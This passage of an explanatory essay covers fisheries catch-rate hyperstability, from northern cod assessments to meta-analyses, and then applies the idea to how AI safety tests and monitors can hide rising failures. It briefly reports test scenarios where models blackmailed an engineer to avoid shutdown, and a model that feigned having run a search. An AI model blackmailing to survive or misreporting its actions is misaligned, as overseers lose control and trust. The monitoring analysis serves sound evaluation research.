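| 1978–1979 | fishing effort of offshore fleets |
| 1980–1981 | trawler catch rates |
| 1982 | attempts with both catch rates and the survey |
| 1983 | catch rates alone |
| 1984 | catch rates and the survey separately, then an average |
| 1985 | catch rates from 1977 onwards |
| 1986–1987 | catch rates and the survey separately, with an average in 1987 |
| 1988 | both in one calculation, with about seven times more weight on the survey |
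| 1989 | catch rates and the survey separately, then an average |
| 1990–1991 | both in one calculation |
| 1992, final version | the survey alone |

Hutchings and Myers wrote that from 1978 to 1986 assessors usually took the midpoint between the estimates from catch rates and from the survey. Murphy and Shelton count only four assessments in which the two were averaged, those of 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989. This correction does little to defend the assessors, because in the early 1980s, when they didn't average the two, they often used catch rates alone. Baird and colleagues recall that whenever they used both, the survey gave the lower estimate of the stock, so including catch rates raised the result.

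Murphy and Shelton have a stronger argument about the power curve. Hutchings and Myers fitted one curve to data from 1962 to 1981, when Canadian trawlers replaced most of the foreign fleet. The Canadian trawlers had a higher catchability, meaning they caught more for a given amount of cod. A single curve fitted to both fleets can look hyperstable even if each fleet's catch rate is perfectly proportional to the stock. Suppose the old fleet catches 10 tonnes an hour from a stock of 10 units. The stock then falls to 4 units, and a new fleet with 1.6 times the catchability catches 6.4 tonnes an hour. A curve through these two points has an exponent of about 0.49, although the exponent for each fleet on its own is 1.

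For a few years, assessors mistakenly joined the two series into one, and Murphy and Shelton accept that this inflated the estimates of 1982 to 1984. From 1985 onwards, the assessments used only the later series. Hutchings and Myers also fitted a power curve to catch rates from 1984 to 1991, but they used raw catch rates for one class of trawler. The assessments of the early 1990s corrected for vessel type, season and area, and treated each age of fish separately. When Murphy and Shelton repeated the comparison with those data, the power curve differed visibly from a straight line only for five- and six-year-old cod, and the difference was small.

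On their reading, the index followed the stock reasonably well from 1978 to 1984, was too high in 1985 and 1986, and came closer again in 1987. After about 1988 it rose while the stock declined. They suggest that boats had become more efficient or that cod had concentrated in a small area, and the second explanation fits what Rose and Kulka found. The two sides largely agree about the final years but disagree about the mid-1980s, when lower quotas might still have saved the fishery.

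Murphy and Shelton are less convincing on the gap between the two indices. They accept that catch rates rose more than the survey index did, but treat the difference in slope as unimportant in itself. Two indices proportional to the same stock would rise by the same percentage, apart from noise, so at least one of these was misleading.

Their defence also depends on the survey, because they judge the catch rates against stock estimates that were fitted to survey data. Myers and Cadigan used the same kind of data but assumed something different about its errors, and they estimated that the number of cod fell by roughly three quarters between 1985 and 1991. If they are right, catch rates became misleading around 1985, several years earlier than Murphy and Shelton believe. Shelton's later finding has a similar limitation, because he also used the survey as his standard of comparison.

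### The anomalous survey of 1986

The largest single overestimate was in the 1987 assessment, and an independent survey contributed substantially to it. In 1986 the research vessel caught far more cod per tow than in earlier years. A stock of slow-growing fish couldn't have increased that much in a year, but assessors had a plausible explanation. The water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, which might have kept cod out of reach of the survey net. Catches of some lightly fished flatfish had also dropped in those two surveys. The 1986 value therefore seemed roughly right, and the low values before it seemed wrong.

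The assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Within three years, Baird and colleagues had cut their estimate for 1986 to about 60% of that, or about 0.9 million tonnes. The difference matters for a quota because a catch of 266,000 tonnes would be 18% of the larger stock but 30% of the smaller one.

Murphy and Shelton consider the 1986 survey by far the biggest cause of the inflated estimate, and note that the catch-rate index hardly changed that year. But the index was itself inflated, and may have made the freak survey result easier to believe. It had been climbing for years and had always implied a larger stock than the survey did, so when the survey jumped, the gap narrowed and the two separate sources seemed to agree. Nobody can now say how much difference this made.

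A survey can go wrong in this way even if the vessel makes many tows and catches fish of many ages. If the net works unusually well one autumn, because of the weather, the crew or the behaviour of the cod, the survey overestimates the number of fish at every age. Myers and Cadigan estimated that errors in the northern cod survey were correlated at about 0.85 between ages in the same year. The standard model treated those errors as independent, so it counted ten age groups as ten independent measurements. At that correlation, they provide about as much information on the year's overall stock as 1.2 independent ones. Myers and Cadigan wanted managers to set catches low enough that two overestimates in a row would not lead to overfishing.

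Assessors began to doubt the 1986 result in the autumn of 1988 and confirmed the overestimate early in 1989, once they had the full survey and commercial data for 1988. At the cautious fishing rate that Canada used as its reference, the new estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, less than half the previous quota. The actual quota was 235,000 tonnes. According to Baird and colleagues, that catch was expected to leave the stock about as large at the end of the year as at the start.

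This does not fit the standard account well. By 1989 managers had an assessment that supported a much smaller catch, but they allowed nearly twice that amount. Catch rates from the crowded southern grounds may have made the situation look less urgent, and they were still used in the assessments of 1990 and 1991. But Murphy and Shelton trace much of the overestimate in those last assessments to the survey, which had found large numbers of young cod born in 1986 and 1987. Most of those fish disappeared from the survey by the age of five or six. The standardised catch-rate index for the whole fleet did give a warning about a year before the closure, when it fell sharply in 1991 even though catch rates within the Bonavista corridor were still rising.

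### Did the cod move south, or did boats fish out the north?

Cod disappeared from the northern part of their range before the southern part. Migrating fish may have gathered further south, perhaps because of colder water, which could have raised catch rates there even without heavy fishing. Or fleets may have fished out the north while the southern fish stayed where they were. In that case, the high southern catch rates came from the last part of the stock that the fleets had not yet depleted.

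Rose and Kulka's evidence favours movement, at least in part. As the stock fell, catch rates and fish density rose in the south, which is hard to explain if the southern cod stayed put. But those cod could have crowded together without any fish arriving from the north, so the higher density doesn't prove a long migration. Hutchings reports that the southward change in biomass came without a shift in the distribution of cod, and concludes from a review of other research that excessive fishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. Survey catches show where fish are each autumn but not where they came from, so they can't rule out some movement in a stock that was shrinking everywhere.

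Other researchers thought that many of the missing cod had moved inshore or died of natural causes. In a government working paper, *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, Winters and Brattey (1998) compared three explanations: overfishing that surveys had missed since the mid-1980s, a sudden rise in natural deaths in the early 1990s, and a change in migration that left cod in coastal waters during the winter. Winters had attacked the use of catch rates in 1986. He and Brattey rejected the overfishing explanation because trap catches, coastal gillnets and tagging studies seemed to agree with the research surveys until the early 1990s. They could not rule out a move inshore, where test fishing after the closure found good concentrations of cod.

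Their evidence from traps needs careful interpretation. A cod trap is a large fixed net that fishers set every summer at one of a limited number of well-known sites. It doesn't follow the fish, which removes one source of hyperstability. But the sites are good because cod come to them, so traps could stay full while fish became scarce elsewhere. Traps also catch mostly young cod. Gillnets take older fish, and Murphy and Shelton confirmed their opponents' finding that gillnet catch rates in the southern coastal area declined from the late 1980s while the trawlers' index was rising. The gillnet data come only from boats over 35 feet long, which landed a small share of the coastal catch, but they suggest that some fishers could see the loss of older cod before the trawler fleet did.

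Winters and Brattey also raised a good objection to Myers and Cadigan's estimates. If the stock had fallen steadily since 1985, the research survey's catchability would have had to triple between 1987 and 1991, even though the vessel used the same gear and procedures throughout. Crowding alone wouldn't cause that, because when sites are chosen at random, a few very large catches and many empty tows still average out correctly over many surveys, although any single survey becomes less reliable. Catchability could have tripled only if cod had changed their behaviour, for instance by staying closer to the bottom or moving into the survey area.

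The case for a sudden rise in natural deaths was equally sensitive to assumptions. When Myers and Cadigan treated the survey errors as independent, an enormous increase in natural mortality in the winter of 1991 seemed necessary to explain the data. When they allowed the errors to be correlated across ages, the estimated increase was 0.31 with a standard error of 0.43, which is indistinguishable from zero. Every version of their model with correlated errors showed very heavy fishing of older cod in 1989 and 1990, at rates above 1, even when they let natural mortality rise. With ordinary natural mortality, a rate of 1 means that boats take nearly 60% of the fish in a year. When they added data from 1993, they found a statistically significant rise in natural mortality after 1991 but distrusted it, partly because that year's survey had caught no cod older than eight.

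The current official model gives natural deaths a much larger role. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the natural mortality rate of cod aged five and over climbs from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a rate of 2.5, about 92% of those fish would die within a year even without fishing. Models of this kind estimate natural mortality from fish that disappear but are not in the estimated catch, so cod that left the survey area can be counted as deaths. The department says the causes of the large changes are not fully understood. If the estimate is roughly right, though, lower quotas based on a better index would have left more cod in the sea in 1991 but might not have prevented the final crash.

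Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, 2.3 times the limit below which it would class the stock as critical. It gives a 70% probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone", but warns that lower reference points account for part of the apparent improvement.

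## How common and how strong is hyperstability?

The northern cod became famous because it collapsed, so it is a poor guide to what normally happens. *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, by Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), is the best-known attempt to find out what is normal. They compiled 297 series from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine research in the North Atlantic. Each series paired catch rates with estimates of abundance from research trawl surveys, and they fitted the power curve to each. The 297 series are not separate fisheries, because they cover only about ten species and include different ages of fish and types of gear.

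Harley and colleagues used a random-effects model in which each series has its own exponent, b, drawn from a wider distribution. They estimated the centre and spread of that distribution from the data for three groups: cod, flatfish and gadiformes (the order that includes cod, haddock and hake). The average b was between 0.64 and 0.75. Cod showed the least hyperstability, but 76% of its distribution still lay below 1.

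With an exponent in that range, catch rates fall by 36 to 41% when a stock halves, and by 64 to 70% when it shrinks by 80%. The typical index understates a decline but still shows it. A manager who sees catch rates halve should suspect that the stock has shrunk by 60% or more.

Exponents vary widely around these averages. If the exponents for cod roughly follow a bell curve centred on 0.75, about a quarter of cod series have an exponent above 1, another quarter have one below 0.5, and only about 2% have one below zero, meaning that catch rates rise as fish disappear.

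Noise makes the typical decline harder to see. Even the flatfish indices, which were the most precise, had a median scatter of about 42% of the mean, more than the 38% drop that a halved stock would cause at b = 0.7.

### How a noisy survey makes a fair index look hyperstable

The survey researchers use to estimate b has its own errors. In the following invented example, the catch rate is exactly proportional to the stock, but the survey is always wrong by a factor of two, too low half the time and too high the other half.

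| Year | True stock | Catch per hour | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 800 |

The true exponent is 1, but an ordinary regression of catch rate on survey estimate, both on a log scale, gives 0.5. The survey estimates vary sixteenfold while the catch rate varies only fourfold, and the regression treats all of the survey's variation as real changes in the number of fish. It therefore underestimates how strongly catch rates respond to abundance.

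Adding more years with the same kind of error doesn't help, because the slope stays at 0.5. More tows in each survey would help, because they make each estimate more accurate. A bigger real change in the stock would also help. If the true stock had varied sixteenfold, with the same survey errors, the regression would have given a slope of 0.8. Hicks cites Dunn and colleagues (2000), who found that with fewer than nine pairs of observations, b can be estimated accurately only if the stock has declined a great deal.

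Regressing the survey on the catch rate gives the right answer here only because these catch rates contain no noise. Real catch rates are noisy, and the noise makes the swapped regression's estimate of b too high. Dividing the spread of the catch rates by the spread of the survey, as in the study of Californian sand bass and kelp bass, gives a b of 0.71. Whichever line is used, estimating b correctly requires some idea of how large the errors in each measure are.

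Harley and colleagues used a measurement-error model to deal with this. As Hicks describes it, the model treats each survey result as an imperfect measurement of the true abundance, and the true abundances as draws from a common distribution. In the example above, an analyst who knew the size of the survey's errors could calculate that half the variance in its log estimates was noise, and would double the slope to 1.

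They also tested the method on simulated data with a known exponent, and its estimates were about 10% too high. Correcting for this lowers the averages to roughly 0.58 to 0.68. The remaining bias makes hyperstability look weaker than it is, whereas uncorrected survey noise would make it look stronger. The estimates are still reliable only if the surveys are proportional to abundance, which is not guaranteed. Hicks mentions a survey of cusk, a relative of cod, that seemed to be hyperdepleted.

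### Later comparisons

*Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (Burgess, Costello and colleagues, 2014) collected published exponents for 39 populations of fish and other aquatic animals. The median was 0.56. The exponent was below 1 in 82% of the populations and below 0.5 in 36%, including five of the six populations of small schooling fish from open water. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because researchers have more reason to estimate an exponent where they already suspect catch rates are misleading.

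Burgess and colleagues also compared changes in range with changes in abundance for 142 harvested marine populations. In the median population, a 1% change in abundance came with a 0.03% change in range. Only 6% had ranges that shrank fast enough to bring b below 0.5 without the effect of skilled skippers or better gear. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna were extreme exceptions, with ranges that shrank proportionally faster than their numbers.

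They mainly wanted to know whether fishing would stay profitable until a species was extinct. With b at 0.56, the cost of catching each fish rises by about 47% when the stock halves. The price fishers receive typically rises by only about 0.12% for each 1% drop in supply, so a halved catch would raise it by about 9%. Fishing therefore becomes less profitable as the fish become scarce, which discourages further effort even without a quota. In their model, fishing can stay profitable despite the scarcity when b is lower than the percentage by which price rises for a 1% drop in supply. b is typically well above that level, but for some schooling species it is not.

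Exponents are much lower in Wisconsin sport fishing. Mosley and colleagues, who found no consistent effect of lake habitat, estimated b separately for six species. The last column applies their exponents to a loss of 80% of the fish.

| Species | Estimated b | Implied fall in catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow perch | 0.06 | 10% |
| Black crappie | 0.22 | 29% |
| Bluegill | 0.25 | 33% |
| Smallmouth bass | 0.28 | 36% |
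| Largemouth bass | 0.44 | 51% |
| Walleye | 0.76 | 71% |

With the exponent for yellow perch, anglers would hardly notice the loss of four fish in five. Some of these values may be too low, however. Mosley and colleagues corrected for noise in the electrofishing surveys by adding simulated noise 1,000 times, measuring how much further the exponent fell, and adding that amount back. In the four-year example, this would raise the estimate from 0.5 to only about 0.67, when the right answer is 1. The method works well only if survey errors are small compared with the real differences between lakes. The published intervals are also too narrow. The one for yellow perch, 0.04 to 0.09, reflects only the simulated survey noise and omits the ordinary uncertainty of a sample of 88 observations.

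The walleye estimate has an error in the other direction. When Mosley and colleagues checked the electrofishing results against estimates from tagged fish, they found that the electrofishing catch was itself hyperstable, with an exponent of 0.66 when they measured density by lake area and 0.78 when they used shoreline length. An index compared with a hyperstable survey is more hyperstable relative to the actual fish density than it appears. Multiplying the exponents gives about 0.5 to 0.6, instead of 0.76.

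The Wisconsin study mostly compares different lakes, and the resulting exponents may not describe what happens as a single lake loses its fish. For largemouth bass the two methods seem to agree, since the Camp Lake experiment, which followed a decline, gave an exponent of 0.47. *I will look for you, I will find you* (2020) also found substantial hyperstability in bluegill, black crappie and yellow perch, using data from hundreds of Wisconsin lakes between 1990 and 2019. This supports the low exponents for these small species, but the evidence is not fully independent because it covers the same state and many of the same years.

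The 2025 study of steelhead in British Columbia found a moderate exponent, closer to the results from the sea. According to Wild Steelheaders, a manager who assumed that catch rates there were proportional to abundance would overestimate the number of steelhead by 28% after the population fell by half, and by 109% after it fell by 90%.

These later studies do little to change the 2001 figures for commercial sea fisheries, but they show that the exponent can be far lower in sport fisheries. They also show that it varies a good deal between species, whereas Harley and colleagues found little difference.

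### New fisheries can show the opposite

Hicks found that catch rates fell faster than abundance in four stocks of orange roughy, a deep-water fish, off New Zealand and Australia. One would expect the reverse, because orange roughy gather in dense groups to spawn, which should keep catch rates high as the stock declines. The median exponent for an unstudied stock was 1.56, with a 90% interval from 0.61 to 4.34, and the probability that it was above 1 was 83%. Halving the assumed rate of natural deaths reduced that probability to 72%.

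Hicks had catch data from the start of these fisheries, whereas people had been fishing the main North Atlantic stocks for centuries before research surveys began. The first boats to reach a new ground may quickly remove the densest groups of fish, leaving a large but scattered stock that is harder to catch. Trawling may also disturb the fish so that they stop gathering in their usual places.

A 2000 assessment of orange roughy on the Challenger Plateau, west of New Zealand, relied on catch rates alone. It put the spawning stock at 3% of its unfished size, and the authorities cut the quota to one tonne. A survey in 2009 put the stock at about 35%. Hicks considers it impossible for such a slow-growing species to have recovered that fast, so either fish had moved in from elsewhere or the existing ones had changed where they gathered. If the existing fish had changed where they gathered, the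 catch rates had made the stock look far smaller than it was.

In other fisheries, catch rates are roughly proportional to abundance. Hicks cites Dunn and colleagues (2000), who judged proportionality a reasonable assumption for many New Zealand stocks, although their results varied widely. The catch rate for southern blue whiting, which also gather in groups, tracked abundance well.

### Total catches that stay level before a collapse

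*The dynamics of collapse in world fisheries* (Mullon, Fréon and Cury, 2005) examined 1,519 catch series from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, covering about 50 years. It found 366 collapses, nearly one for every four series. About 33% of the collapses followed a long, steady decline, and 45% came after several rises and falls. The remaining 21% were plateau-shaped, meaning that catches stayed high and fairly stable for a long time and then suddenly fell. The 21% is the share of collapses with this catch pattern, not a rate of hyperstability.

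These are total catches, which equal the catch rate multiplied by effort. If a stock halves and the fleet doubles its hours at sea, the total catch stays level while the catch per hour halves. In that case b is 1, and a manager who divided catch by effort would see the decline. Mullon and colleagues explain the plateaus in much the same way. In their model, fishing pressure increases unnoticed until the stock is so small that it also reproduces less well.

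The 21% figure shows that a steady total catch is weak evidence of a healthy stock unless fishing effort has been steady too. It is not the share of collapses that hyperstable catch rates concealed. It is also not the chance that a stable catch will end in collapse, because calculating that would require counting the plateaus that didn't.

### Pooling several species in one index

Many fisheries catch several species at once and report a single combined catch rate. Kleiber and Maunder (2008), in *Inherent bias in using aggregate CPUE to characterize abundance*, showed that this combined rate can be misleading even when each species' catch rate is proportional to its abundance. The catchability of the combined stock is an average of the species' catchabilities, weighted by how common each species is, so it changes when the mix of species changes.

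Suppose there are 1,000 fish of each of two species, and an hour of fishing initially catches four of the easily caught species and one of the other. If neither breeds, about 670 of the other species remain when the easily caught species is down to 200. The combined index is then hyperdepleted, because the catch rate has fallen by 71%, from five fish an hour to about 1.5, while the total number of fish has fallen by only 57%.

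Kleiber and Maunder proved that this always happens when fishing begins on an untouched set of species with different catchabilities, provided that fishing drives the changes. The combined index also exaggerates the early recovery when fishing eases. The long-term result depends on how fast each species reproduces. If the easily caught species breeds so quickly that 800 remain, while the other drops to 200, the index is hyperstable, because the total has halved but the catch rate has fallen by only 32%.

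In 5,000 simulated pairs of species, hyperstability appeared only when the more easily caught species also bred faster, and the difference in breeding rate was larger than the difference in catchability. Kleiber and Maunder think this is uncommon, because fleets tend to target large fish, which usually reproduce slowly. They discuss a well-known claim by Myers and Worm, based on catch rates combined across species, that large predatory fish had declined to less than 10% of their original numbers. Combining species probably made that decline look worse than it was. But if catchability also changes over time, as it often does, the direction of the error is unpredictable.

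### A base rate

For a long-established commercial sea fishery, a reasonable first guess for the exponent b is about 0.65. Catch rates would then fall by about 36% when the stock halves. The chance that b is below 1 is roughly three in four or a little higher, and the chance that it is below 0.5 is perhaps one in four to one in three. A completely flat index during a serious decline is possible but unusual, and assuming one requires evidence specific to that fishery, such as known spawning sites.

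For sport fishing on lakes, the guess for the exponent should be lower, perhaps 0.2 to 0.5, except for walleye. In a new fishery on dense groups of fish, catch rates may well fall faster than the stock. All these estimates come from fisheries with a second measure of abundance. Nobody knows whether the exponents are similar in fisheries without one, which rely most on catch rates.

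## What takes the place of the fish in AI safety monitoring?

In the most direct comparison, a model's failures take the place of the fish, testers are the fleet, kinds of task are the fishing grounds, and the number of failures found per day of testing is the catch rate. The true quantity is still the production rate. No published work on AI safety seems to use the fisheries concept, so this mapping is probably new and untested.

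But software engineers have borrowed from ecology before. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated automated software testing as a search for new species. Estimates of what remained undiscovered were worst early in a search, because the testing program changed where it looked as it found things.

People want fish and don't want failures, and this changes which errors are dangerous.

### Which errors are dangerous

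The table applies the power curve to failures, with exponents of 0.5 and 2 as examples.

| | b below 1 (here 0.5) | b above 1 (here 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rise fourfold | Index only doubles: false reassurance | Index rises sixteenfold: false alarm |
| Failures fall to a quarter | Index falls only to a half: false alarm | Index falls to a sixteenth: false reassurance |

For fish, all four verdicts are reversed. A fishery manager should worry most about a hyperstable index when the stock is shrinking, whereas an AI developer should worry most about one when failures are increasing. The developer should also worry about an exponent above 1 when failures are falling, because the model then looks safer than it is.

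Pest controllers also count things they want fewer of. Nafus, Hanslowe and Goetz (2025), in *The accuracy of capture per unit effort in predicting density*, studied brown treesnakes, an invasive species that has wiped out native animals on Guam. They marked the snakes in a fenced five-hectare plot of forest and tracked the population for about six years, during which it ranged from 117 snakes down to 15. At night, observers walked 29 parallel paths and counted the snakes they saw. When the researchers used data from only one or two paths, the predicted population stayed level while the real one declined. Using fewer nights reduced accuracy much less than using fewer paths.

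Nafus and colleagues note that hyperstability can lead to the collapse of a fishery but may be a safeguard in pest control, because people keep hunting when the numbers are inflated, even if some of that work is unnecessary. Their use of the term is a little loose. Sightings per kilometre varied more than a hundredfold over the study and snake density only about tenfold, so the raw sighting rate was hardly flat. The densities they predicted from it were too high when snakes were few. Clearer cases come from the crown-of-thorns starfish, which divers cull to protect coral. *Culling corallivores improves short-term coral recovery under bleaching scenarios* cites two studies that compared catch rates with known densities, and both found hyperstability.

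### One starting point, three outcomes

Suppose a model has 1,000 failures spread over 50 task areas, with 20 in each. A day of testing in one area finds a tenth of the failures there, so testers find two a day wherever they work. Suppose also that every failure is equally common in real use, so the production failure rate is proportional to the total number of failures. The table shows three possible scenarios from this starting point. In each, testers end up working in ten of the 50 areas.

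| | Failures in the ten tested areas | Failures in the other 40 | Total | Finds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Testers follow the remaining failures | 200 | 0 | 200 (down 80%) | 2 (no change) |
| Testers keep to the same ten areas | 200 | 2,400 | 2,600 (up 160%) | 2 (no change) |
| Developers fix only what testers find | 20 | 800 | 820 (down 18%) | 0.2 (down 90%) |

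If the mechanism behind the cod catch rates is applied literally to AI safety monitoring, it hides improvement. But testing the same areas every time hides deterioration, and fixing only the problems testers find makes a system seem safer than it is.

### Testers follow the remaining failures

Here developers have cleared 40 areas, and the testers still find two failures a day because they have moved to the ten areas that still contain failures, much as trawlers moved to the last dense schools of cod. If the testers had chosen among all 50 areas at random, their average would have dropped from 2 failures a day to 0.4.

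A developer who trusts the finds per day will think that months of work have achieved nothing. This is the safer kind of error, but it may still lead the developer to hold back a model that is ready or abandon a method that works.

Something similar happened with air pollution monitoring in Britain. In the 1960s, more than 1,000 sites measured black smoke, a form of fine soot. By the mid-1990s, only 35 were still running. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor, 2014) reports that the sites that closed were generally the cleaner ones, while the few new sites were in dirtier places. Official averages therefore understated how much the air had improved. Zidek and colleagues estimated how likely each site was to be in the network and gave less weight to the likelier ones, which greatly reduced the estimated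 number of places that broke the legal limit.

AI researchers do much the same when they build test sets out of a model's failures. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that as long as a model makes any errors, someone can probably assemble a test set on which it scores zero. If a developer builds a new set this way for each model, every model scores zero, however much better it is than the last. The exponent is therefore 0 by construction, unless the developer also records how long the failures took to find. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that selecting examples a model gets wrong can leave out entire skills that the model has already mastered. Both papers are about language understanding, but the reasoning also applies to safety tests.

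### Testers keep to the same areas

In this case the testers never leave their ten areas, which stay at 20 failures each while the other 40 areas go from 20 to 60 each. Testers who chose areas at random would now find 5.2 failures a day instead of 2.

At the end, the testers report the same figures as when they followed the failures: ten areas, 20 failures in each, and two finds a day. Those figures fit a model with 200 failures and a model with 2,600 equally well. A log of where the testers worked would help somewhat, since it would show whether they had moved. But it wouldn't show whether the total number of failures had risen, because failures in the areas they never visited could just as easily have fallen.

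Many AI safety tests do stay in one place. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. It classed 170 of them (81%) as covering only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of already understood risks, and two to find problems nobody had foreseen. About a third of the benchmarks documented their own blind spots. A developer who relied on these benchmarks would be unlikely to notice if failures were increasing outside the areas they test, though the review doesn't show that this is happening.

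Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a mathematical version of the problem. Their model concerns what an AI system is able to do, as opposed to how often it fails. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the system's real level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

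F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Suppose no test can detect anything above level 5. Then r is zero beyond 5, and raising y from 5 to 8 adds nothing to the integral. The estimates stay exactly where they were while the system becomes more dangerous, and each further step in danger adds a full step to the error. This is an index with an exponent of 0. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, so that there is some limit to how late a warning can come.

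### Developers fix only what testers find

Now the testers report every failure they find in their ten areas, and developers fix most of them. Failures in those areas drop from 200 to 20, while the other 40 areas do not change. Finds per day fall by 90%, but the total number of failures falls by only 18%, from 1,000 to 820. That corresponds to an exponent of about 11.6, whereas the median for orange roughy, where catch rates fell unusually fast, was 1.56. If failures in the other areas had also grown by 22.5%, the total would be back at 1,000 and finds per day would still be down 90%.

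Long-distance tuna fleets produced a milder version of this. *Folly and fantasy in the analysis of spatial catch rate data* (Walters, 2003) describes a catch-rate index as a large table with a row for each year and a column for each patch of sea. Most cells are empty because no boat went there. Averaging only the filled cells means assuming that catch rates in the empty ones would have been the same. When Japanese longline boats spread across the Pacific in the 1950s, catch rates dropped sharply on the first grounds they fished, while much of the ocean was still unfished. Walters filled the empty cells with the first catches that boats later made in those places and found that the stocks had declined less than the simple averages implied.

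Walters suggests filling in zeros for patches that boats have abandoned because the fish have gone. For an AI model, neither filling in zeros nor keeping the old values is safe. Zero is right for the 40 areas that developers have cleared, and the old value of 20 is right for areas that nobody has touched. If an update has tripled the failures in an area, no past value is right. The developer can't tell which case applies to an area without testing it.

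The closest AI example comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026). Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct, averaged over three such tests, fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training examples also gave good ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more data.

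But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

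A large drop in a test score can also reflect a real improvement. In the same study, a much smaller set of training conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test scores just as much and gave better results on the broader audit. The original tests could not distinguish the narrow fix from the broad one. This is partly Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any wish to game the test, as when developers conscientiously repair every failure that testers report.

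### Safe behaviour as the fish

Safe behaviour could instead take the place of the fish, since people want more of it. A hyperstable index then hides a loss, as it does in a fishery. Suppose a model behaves safely in 40 of 50 areas and an update cuts this to 20. If the developer keeps only the tests from areas where the model still does well, the pass rate doesn't change, although the model is now safe in half as many areas. This could happen without intent to deceive, for instance if staff discard failed tests as faulty or out of date.

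That mapping fits the cod more closely, but it seems to describe AI testing less well. Test designers often do the reverse and build challenge sets. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

A pass rate also barely moves when failures are rare. If failures rise from 10 to 50 per 100,000 turns, safe turns fall from 99,990 to 99,950, a drop of 0.04%. Even a pass rate exactly proportional to safe behaviour would look flat when rounded to a whole percentage. An exponent of 0.5 would do little further harm. If the index is 100% for a perfectly safe model, the failures it implies would rise from 5 to 25 per 100,000 turns, still a fivefold increase. We can therefore infer very little about the exponent for failures from the exponent for passes. Where misbehaviour is rare, it makes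 more sense to track failures.

### Scores stuck at zero and unread reports

On the power curve, a catch rate reaches zero only when the fish are gone. The failure rate measured by a safety test can reach zero much sooner, because the test contains a limited number of prompts. If a model fails on 10 in every 100,000 prompts of a certain kind, a test of 1,000 such prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. At 50 in 100,000, the chance is still 61%. So if an update raised the rate from 10 to 50, the developer would more likely than not find no failures in the tests before and after it.

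Divers who cull starfish have a related problem. Pratchett and Caballes (2025), in *Detectability of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish and Consequences for Culling or Removal*, found that at least 20% of the starfish go undetected even in intensive searches of small areas. If divers always miss the same share, the trend in their counts isn't distorted, but a count of zero does not prove that the reef is clear.

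Scores can also bunch together before they reach the end of the scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores were so close together that the test could barely separate them. A small difference between two models on such a test may be due to chance or to the wording of the prompts.

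A limit on how many flagged conversations people can review has the same effect as the time an angler needs to land a fish. Suppose a monitor flags conversations for staff to check, all the flags are correct, and the staff can check 20 a day. The number of confirmed failures doubles if flags rise from 10 to 20 a day, but stays at 20 if they then rise to 400. A ceiling on the catch hides the early part of a fishery's decline, when fish are still plentiful, while a ceiling on reviews hides the later and worse part of an increase in failures. Counting the unchecked flags would reveal the problem.

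### Where the comparison breaks down

A research vessel can pick random points on a chart, but nobody has a complete list of what people might ask a model to do, so the 50 equal areas in the example are a simplification. The nearest equivalent to a random survey is a random sample of actual conversations, in which common tasks appear more often than rare ones. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes a related point about software defects. The frequency of each defect reflects how the tool generates its inputs when the search is automated, and how people use the program when users report the problems.

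Failures also vary far more than cod do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than a single one on the sign-in screen. Some failures also do much more harm than others, yet only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Adding up unlike failures causes the same problem as combining several species in one catch rate. The total can fall when developers fix many trivial failures, even if a few serious ones have become more common.

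A fish stock can grow only as fast as its fish breed and mature, so cod assessors knew that the jump in the 1986 survey couldn't be real growth. An AI model has no such limit, and a single update can create or remove failures in every area overnight. Williams and colleagues report that "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, appeared with the release of GPT-5.1. An exponent that fitted the last five models may therefore be wrong for the next one.

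Repairs can also expose new failures. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a software defect to a closed door, because nobody can encounter the defects behind it until someone fixes the first one. In their model, the hidden defects can't affect more users than the first defect did, because every user has to get past that one to reach them. But testers may keep finding defects at the old rate for some time, even though each repair was a real improvement.

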